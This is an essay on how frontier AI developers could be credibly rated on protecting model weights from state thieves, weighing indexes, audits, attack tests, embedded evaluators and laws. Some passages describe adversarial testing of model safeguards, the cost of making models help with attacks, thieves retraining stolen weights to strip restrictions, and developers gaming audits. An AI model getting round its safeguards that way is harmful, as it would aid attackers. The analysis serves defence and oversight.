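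For the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public material up to June 3, 2026 and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weight the 37 indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

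None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to information security, although the institute's website describes the index as a rating of companies on "key safety and security domains". The subject comes up within the Risk Treatment indicator, which covers containment (keeping the weights from being stolen or escaping), safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and continuous monitoring. If an expert gave equal weight to the six domains, the four indicators in this domain, and the four topics within Risk Treatment, containment would account for 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1%, of the overall grade.

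Some other indicators have security-related names but don't measure how secure the developer is. "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" concerns rewards for finding safety flaws in how a model behaves, and "User Privacy" concerns whether models expose or misuse users' data. The index also covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, including testing whether a model could help someone hack others, but a developer could do this well and still have weak protection against theft.

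The institute writes that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) describes the grades as a governance benchmark, not a certification, which seems right. Anthropic's C+ and xAI's F are not evidence that Anthropic's weights are harder to steal than xAI's.

Stelling and colleagues cover security in more detail, but only a handful of their 65 criteria concern it. They score each criterion from 0%, for a framework that doesn't mention it, to 100%, for one that meets the highest possible standard. For the security measures themselves, Amazon got 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10% and xAI 0%. Scores varied more here than in any other part of their section on reducing risks.

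Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly each framework sets out the level of security a model needs as it becomes more capable, and the order was quite different. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, got 90%, though Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta got 75%, with Google DeepMind earning part of its score by referring to RAND's security levels. OpenAI got 10% because it does not specify what level would be enough. Meta's score depends heavily on the criterion. Its framework, for instance, allows only a small number of experts to access its most dangerous models, but contains little about how Meta would enforce this.

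Hardly any of the frameworks offer proof that their security measures work. Only Anthropic and OpenAI mention outside checks on whether their security is sufficient. Both scored 25% for this, because Anthropic had not made the audits mandatory and OpenAI had not described them for its most dangerous category of models. Amazon scored highest for showing that its measures work, at 50%, because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of them.

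Of the three, only AI Lab Watch has a category directly about state attackers. It grades companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions", which is nearly the same standard as RAND's SL5. A company would need that protection in place by the time AI greatly speeds up research and development.

This category makes up 12% of the overall score, but no company scored more than 5% in it. Anthropic's 3% contributed less than half a point to its total of 27. The low scores fit Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attacks, but they also mean the category can't distinguish a developer with fairly good security from one with poor security. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the website in September 2025, so its scores don't reflect what developers have done since.

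### Secure models and secure companies

In other grades, "security" means how well a model resists attempts to make it misbehave. RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) presented in August 2025, grades models from A to F. At launch it covered more than 40 models and tested each with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts, which try to trick the model. It also reviews each model's documentation. An A means that a business can use the model with relatively little risk, not that the developer's servers are secure.

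Headlines can blur this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported in March that an independent audit had found Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be the most secure model yet. The auditor, the British company Holistic AI, had tried and failed to get the model to ignore its built-in restrictions, but had not examined whether anyone could steal the model.

A newer example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), measures the same property in money. The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get each one to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Such tests have an advantage over scans and document grades because the testers directly observe what they want to measure. The price of getting around a model's safeguards is also easier to interpret than a letter grade.

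But a thief who has the weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can also retrain the model to drop its restrictions. The safeguards that earn a model a high place on such a leaderboard then offer little protection. They may even make theft more attractive to a state that wants to use the model for an attack, because ordinary paid access would not be enough.

### Disclosure and security

One objection to grading companies on their documents is that it rewards them for writing about security, whether or not they have it. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this. They note that a company with strong but poorly documented practices might score lower than one with weaker practices and better documentation. They also note that they check whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company could also break its commitments. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the usual report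 on its test results, although it had committed to sharing them.

Amazon got the highest security score partly because its framework has nearly three pages on security, including the names of the encryption standards it uses. xAI got 0% because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon may well have better security than xAI, since it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but the scores don't show this. If xAI copied Amazon's three pages into its own framework, its score would rise even if its security stayed the same.

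Disclosure is also an awkward measure of security in particular, because some of the most important details are dangerous to publish. An attacker could use a list of the employees who can copy the weights, or a description of what sets off an alarm. A sensible developer will therefore keep such details secret and publish harmless ones, such as the name of a standard encryption method, so graders see only the details that matter least.

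The security details that developers publish may also concern assets other than model weights. An OpenAI document on protecting customers' data, apparently from November 2024, describes guards, video surveillance and badge or biometric checks at the company's facilities. It covers OpenAI's own premises, but the weights may be in someone else's data center. Nearly all frontier developers' safety policies do at least mention the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 with provisions on protecting them. Because such provisions are so common, their presence is little help in judging any one developer.

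Cybernews's *AI Trustworthiness Ranking* of 2026 shows how far transparency can raise an overall score. It rated 500 AI companies on public information about their security, privacy, transparency and reputation. The companies averaged 90 out of 100 for transparency and 32 for security, according to Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness*. The lowest-scoring of 21 sectors still averaged 54 overall, and office software averaged 78, above Cybernews's threshold for a leader in trustworthiness. ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure* reports that public reviews count for 35% of the overall score.

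The *AI Safety Index* shows signs of the same effect. The five companies that answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai) are the five with the highest grades. If answering had nothing to do with the grades, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. xAI came fourth in the previous edition, when it answered the survey, but seventh in this one, when it did not. One indicator directly credits companies for taking part.

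This does not prove that the answers raised the grades. Companies with better safety practices have more to report and so more reason to answer. The experts also had other reasons to mark xAI down, including a lack of evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, scored 0.87, almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88.

Defenders of these grades can reply that a refusal to disclose is informative. If customers could trust whatever a developer proved about its security, the developer with the best security would have good reason to publish its proof, and customers would then assume that the silent ones were worse. The best of those would then have a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stayed silent, a process economists call unraveling.

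The argument works only if proof is believable, cheap to produce and safe to publish, and if customers care about it. Publishing the details of a defense against spies is not safe, so silence about them means little. The argument is much stronger for broader facts, such as which RAND level a developer aims for or whether an outside reviewer has confirmed that it got there, because publishing them hardly helps an attacker. Google DeepMind named its levels, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI can't easily defend that silence on security grounds, though it may have had other reasons, such as doubts about RAND's scale or fear of legal liability.

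Silence may also mean only that a developer shares the evidence with some people and not others. OpenAI gives customers its SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's review of its controls, on request. A grader who counts only public documents would miss this report, and would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't exist.

Graders can avoid part of the problem by observing what companies do instead of reading what they write. When Wiz tried to tell companies about their leaked secrets, almost half of its messages failed to reach anyone or got no answer, and many companies had no official channel for such reports. A company that can't receive a warning about a leaked key has a weakness, however well it describes its security. OpenAI, by contrast, pays outsiders who report flaws and promises not to pursue them for testing in good faith.

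Outsiders can also use documents to spot weakened commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the *AI Safety Index* with the finding that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Anyone can see such a change by comparing two versions of a policy, without access to the company. In May 2025, such a comparison would have revealed that Anthropic's security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, which no scan could have detected.

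However, disclosing a breach can lower a company's score. Cloudflare, a network company that scores AI applications for business customers, gives up to one point for security reports and incident history, and deducts all of it after a recent serious breach. A company that detects and announces such a breach would therefore score lower on this measure than one that failed to notice the same intrusion. The system also gives up to 0.8 points for financial stability, compared with up to one point for security controls such as multifactor authentication.

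The best test of document grades would be to compare them with how often developers' model weights are stolen, but far too few thefts are known. A rough comparison is possible for OpenAI and Anthropic. The outside reviews reported by the *Financial Times* put both companies at or just below SL3, which is consistent with the identical 40% that Stelling and colleagues gave them for security measures. Cybernews's scans suggested a difference, with a D for OpenAI and no major hosting problems at Anthropic. For this one pair of companies, the document grades match the reviews better than the scans do. But if Anthropic is right that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems, the reviewers may have relied on some of the same documents that Stelling and colleagues graded.

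## What a credible rating of AI developers against state attackers would need

Two developers are too few to test a rating on. Marsh McLennan could check Bitsight's scores against about 375 incidents, but nobody has a comparable record of state attacks on AI developers, and there may never be one. A rater would need another basis for its grades, and most of the options require access to the developer.

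### Too few developers and too few known thefts

The statistical case against such a rating is that nobody could work out what a given score implies about the risk of theft by a state. It rests on four premises: calibrating a score takes recorded outcomes from many organizations; there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers; a developer may never find out that a state has copied its model's weights; and attackers change their methods once they know which defenses raise a score.

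The small number of developers would by itself make it hard to test whether a rating predicts theft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts only about five frontier labs. Suppose there are 12 developers, six with good scores and six with bad ones, and that each year states steal model weights from 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. These rates are invented, and the gap between them is large. After five years, a likely tally is one theft in the first group and six in the second. If the scores were worthless, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten. If only half of the thefts were discovered, the likely tally would be one and three, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about six times in ten.

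A rater could get more data by using outcomes at organizations that states already attack in large numbers, such as defense contractors. American contractors that hold sensitive military information have to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and many also have to file a score from a security self-assessment. The Pentagon could compare the scores with the incident reports for thousands of companies without publishing either.

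This is a good reply, but it assumes that whatever protects a parts maker's drawings also protects a file of several terabytes that thousands of chips use constantly. When Sarabi and colleagues applied a model trained on one kind of victim to another, its accuracy fell, and a parts maker and an AI developer may differ more than those two kinds of victim did. The contractors' data would be most useful for attacks that both kinds of company face, such as those on neglected routers. Contractors also report only the intrusions they notice.

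Authorized attack tests deal better with undiscovered thefts, because the testers know whether they reached the weights. A rater could treat each test as an outcome and collect several a year from every developer, but it would need many of them. If ten attempts by equally skilled teams all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Even with a 5% chance per attempt, a state that made five attempts would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once.

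Testers can get more results from each developer by attacking its barriers separately, for instance by starting with a working employee laptop instead of having to hack one first. If they get past the first barrier in 30% of attempts, the second in 20% and the third in 10%, multiplying these gives a 0.6% chance of getting past all three. That calculation assumes the barriers fail independently, which they don't if an attacker can get past all three by recruiting one administrator.

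The hardest problem is that attackers adapt. If a public grade gives credit for isolated networks, a state may put more effort into recruiting the developer's staff, and the grade will then describe defenses against the previous year's operations. Assessors can vary their tests and keep the next ones secret. They can also grade a developer on its most weakly defended route instead of an average, so that a good firewall can't make up for poor vetting. These measures help, but changing the tests makes it harder to compare grades from year to year, which calibration requires.

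A rater could at least calibrate its own assessors. Before each attack test, the assessors would write down how likely the testers are to get past each barrier. Twelve developers with 20 barriers each would provide 240 forecasts a year, enough to show roughly whether events the assessors call 20% likely happen a fifth of the time. This record would show how well the assessors predict what testers can do, but not whether the testers resemble a state attacker.

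### What a good score would mean

Even if somebody solved the calibration problem and knew exactly how an outside-in rating relates to a developer's ability to resist a state, the rating might not be very useful. Suppose that 10% of developers could resist a state. Of those, 95% have a good score, because a company with excellent security usually looks careful from outside. But 80% of the others also have a good score, because scans miss bribed employees and unknown software flaws. The table applies these rates to 1,000 imaginary developers.

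| | Good score | Bad score | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could resist a state | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Could not | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Share that could resist | 11.7% | 2.7% | 10% |

A good score raises the chance that a developer could resist a state from 10% to only about 12%, while a bad score lowers it to about 3%. The general rule is

odds after seeing the score = odds before × (share of resistant developers with that score / share of the others with that score)

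For a good score, the fraction is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. For a bad score, it is 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. A bad score is therefore a useful warning, but a good score is little evidence that a developer could resist a state. The main problem is that 80% of vulnerable developers would get a good score, and better scanning would not lower that share much. It would have to fall to about 11% or less for a good score to mean even a 50% chance of resisting a state.

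The warning is also less dramatic than it seems. Before seeing any score, a buyer should already think it 90% likely that a state could get in, and a bad score raises that to 97%. A bad score is mainly useful for pointing to a specific fault, which criminals could also exploit. It would be more informative if good security were common. If half of all developers could resist a state, a bad score would lower the chance that a particular developer could do so from 50% to 20%, while a good score would raise it only to 54%.

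Now suppose that testers also attack each developer from inside, and that 90% of the resistant developers pass but only 10% of the others do. With the original base rate of 10%, a developer that passes has a 50% chance of being able to resist a state, even without an outside scan. A good outside score raises this to 54% if the errors of the scan and the test are independent, so nearly all of the increase from the base rate comes from the test. The 10% pass rate for vulnerable developers is optimistic, though, since it requires testers who can imitate a state well enough to defeat nine out of ten of them.

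### Audits and the Pentagon's trouble with them

Assessors have four main ways to gather inside evidence.

| Evidence | What the assessors see | Who can check it | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Settings, logs, records and staff interviews, as far as the contract allows | Another auditor with the same access, or a body that supervises auditors | A summary or redacted report |
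| Authorized attack test | Whether a skilled team reached the weights, and whether anyone noticed | Another team, by trying again | The result, the date and the type of attacker imitated |
| Classified government assessment | Potentially all of this, plus intelligence on what states are attempting | Officials and legislators with clearance | Perhaps only a level |
| Resident evaluators | Daily practice over months, including shortcuts | Few people, unless others get similar access | Their findings, minus redactions |

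*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Under the plan, private auditors would verify developers' claims and judge their practices, using confidential material such as governance records. The risks it covers include model theft. Auditors would examine the whole company, because even a model it never releases can cause harm.

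The most useful part of the plan for a rating is its scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. A finding that a developer meets RAND's SL3 would therefore be much less convincing from a level 1 audit than from a level 2 audit.

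In an interview for the website Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss deception as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. A developer could likewise tighten access to its weights for the week of an audit. Unannounced visits and logs that the developer cannot edit would make this harder.

The largest experiment with independent security audits, the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), is on hold. The Pentagon established CMMC in 2019 to make contractors prove that they protect sensitive information. The second of its three levels follows the NIST SP 800-171 standard (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). Starting November 10, 2026, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an independent assessor. The Pentagon suspended that requirement in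 July, after government research suggested that it would drive many businesses out of the defense industry (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026).

There were also too few assessors. In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number at around 100 and quoted experts who thought the program needed thousands. Alspach (2026) reports in *CMMC* that the Pentagon still requires self-assessments and carries out some evaluations itself. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a program that depends less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

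CMMC's troubles are weak evidence against auditing AI developers. The program struggled because it covered many small firms that could not afford it, whereas a dozen rich AI developers could easily pay for audits, and a few teams of auditors would be enough. Those teams would have to be exceptionally good, however, and they would need more than the Pentagon's standard, SP 800-171, which NIST wrote to protect sensitive documents at ordinary contractors. CMMC's third level, as designed, comes closer to what AI developers need because it adds defenses against advanced, persistent attackers and has government assessors do the checking.

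The suspension also deprives a future rater of some data it might have used, since self-assessments are a poor substitute for independent ones. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports that two industry surveys from August found contractors more confident of meeting the requirements but less able to prove it.

### Attack tests and their limits

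An audit can establish that a developer has a rule against copying the weights, and perhaps that the software enforces it. An attack test shows whether a capable team can copy them anyway. It also measures how long the team can work before anyone notices, which no scan or document reveals.

But testers have to obey the law and the terms of their contract. They can send an employee a fake email, but they can't threaten the employee's family or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test. They usually have weeks, while an intelligence service may have years. They would also be reckless to use up an unknown software flaw worth $500,000 on an exercise. Testers can get around some of these limits by assuming that the first step of an attack has succeeded. For example, the developer can simulate a bribed engineer by giving testers an engineer's account and seeing how far they get.

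If the testers reach the weights, a state could probably do so too, but if they fail, the developer has shown only that it can stop a team with their time, tools and permissions. A published result should therefore name the type of attacker that the testers imitated, and it should not support a grade for resisting stronger attackers. Any route to the weights that the testers find has to stay secret at least until the developer has closed it.

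### Assessment by governments

Governments could run harder tests than a private company can. Their intelligence services know which methods other states use, and they know of security flaws that haven't been made public. These services are also the only realistic source of data on thefts that the victim never noticed, because they may find the stolen weights on a foreign network.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are so few frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The institute is discussing a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, to evaluate models before release. It warns that the framework would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up, because developers could release a model once a deadline passed.

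Secrecy makes such assessments hard to use. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns mount*. The framework covers testing models rather than protecting weights, but secrecy would cause the same problem for a security grade. If only the government can read the standard, outsiders can't tell whether a good grade reflects good security or good relations with officials.

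A government also has its own interests. It may be a customer of the developer it is grading, and its intelligence services may prefer to keep a flaw they find in widely used software secret so they can use it in their own operations. Few developers would let a foreign government test their defenses, so each country would probably grade its own developers, and other countries would have little reason to believe the results.

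### Evaluators who work at the developer

Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to that of employees. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

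Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model miss risks that arise earlier, while the company is developing and using it internally. The argument is about the behavior of models, but the same reasoning applies to network security. An auditor who visits for a week sees the official procedure, but may have to stay for a year to see engineers share a password because a deadline is close. Embedded evaluators would need security expertise as well as knowledge of AI. They would also be more people for a foreign intelligence service to try to recruit, so they should not be able to copy the weights.

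METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. An earlier METR review, which was not about security, shows why an outsider should see the unredacted version. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, which readers of the public report alone could not have known. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

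Security findings would need heavier redaction than this, but an evaluator could still tell the public whether the published summary fairly represents the full report without giving anything away to an attacker.

### What laws and proposals ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and developers may redact details that would weaken their security. They must also report critical safety incidents to California authorities, but as signed in 2025, the law counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that a state attacker had quietly copied a model. Anthropic's proposal to count any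 theft of weights would close this gap for thefts that are discovered.

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must then set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, which could include states. The developer sends its safety and security framework to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see no more than a summary.

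Both texts therefore produce descriptions of security rather than grades. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, goes further by naming state attackers as a threat, and it would require developers to secure their whole development environment. The public would still get only a high-level description.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This structure would suit a security audit well, but the accord is voluntary, and the controls that Mascellino describes are meant to stop models from misbehaving rather than to prevent spies from stealing them.

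In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None is explicitly about security, though auditors and embedded evaluators could cover it. The outline is early, and Congress would still have to turn it into law.

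Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. A delay that shrinks a company's lead is better evidence that it takes security seriously than a paragraph in a policy, but it isn't evidence of how secure the weights were afterward.

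### A design that combines them

A workable rating could base the grade on inside tests and use continuous outside scans to flag problems. A clean scan would never raise the grade, but if a scan found an exposed database or an unpatched router, the rater would ask the developer about it and could suspend the grade until it had an answer.

Auditors and attack teams would set the grade using RAND's security levels or something similar. The grade would match the developer's protection on its weakest important route of attack, so a developer with SL4 storage and SL2 vetting would get SL2. Sabotage, which RAND's levels leave out, would need a separate grade. Government testers would have to confirm any claim to SL4 or SL5, because private teams can't imitate the attackers those levels are meant to stop.

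The public entry for a hypothetical developer might read: "Theft of weights: SL3. Tested March 2027. Assurance level 2. Valid for 12 months, or until the weights move to another data center." The assessors could add their estimate of the chance that the developer would stop an attack of that class, such as 70%. They would also publish their record of earlier forecasts so that readers could judge how much to trust the estimate. The full report would go to the developer's board and to a government agency.

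The expiry condition comes from Brundage and colleagues, who warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when one fails. They would also combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. An AI developer rents new data centers and hires hundreds of people in a year, so a security grade without such conditions would soon be out of date.

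A capable intelligence service can probably identify weakly defended developers without a published SL2 grade, and newspapers have already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below SL3. Publishing a lower grade is more likely to help attackers when it reflects a specific, recent weakness. A rater could give the developer a fixed period to repair the weakness before publishing the lower grade, much as researchers do with software flaws. Without a deadline, the developer could keep an outdated grade indefinitely.

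Another objection is that almost every developer would get the same low grade, as in AI Lab Watch's category for state attackers. Those grades would do little to help a customer choose between two chatbots, but a government could learn from them that competition between developers would not give it a supplier that can keep model weights from a determined state.

A good security grade should also not protect a developer from liability. A developer that could answer a lawsuit by pointing to its SL3 grade would have less reason to fix a problem that the assessors had missed. Amodei similarly argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

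### Who pays the rater

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks that issued the securities had paid for the grades. A security auditor hired by the AI developer it assesses has the same incentive to be lenient, because it wants the contract again next year and the developer can look for an easier auditor.

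Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with developers.

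Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent, even though it takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations. METR accepts free use of the companies' models, has about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND program to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The suggestion that the foundation secretly meant the money for METR is a guess, but the other points are reasonable.

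By that account, RAND also has a distant link to Anthropic's investors, and Anthropic says RAND recently assessed the company's security. The unflattering result shows no sign of favoritism. Few people understand both frontier AI and espionage, and many of them have worked for, received money from or know someone at one of a few organizations. Excluding everyone with a connection might leave nobody to do the work. AVERI, which promotes independent audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

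Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would impose a waiting period on people moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. They would have the auditors supervised by a body modeled on the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

Funding a rating through governments or insurers also has drawbacks. A government can pay without needing the developers' goodwill, but its budget depends on politicians whom the developers lobby. Insurers are good customers for ordinary ratings because they lose money if a grade is too generous, but they have less reason to care about espionage, since an undiscovered theft leads to no claim. The most promising arrangement is a levy on all frontier developers, paid into a common fund, with an independent body choosing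 each company's auditor.

A levy would not be enough if the developer could still send the auditor away. Gyges points out that METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. An evaluator in that position has to worry about losing access as well as income, and access may matter more to a nonprofit that takes no fee. The law gives bank supervisors the right to enter banks, and a security rater would need a similar right.
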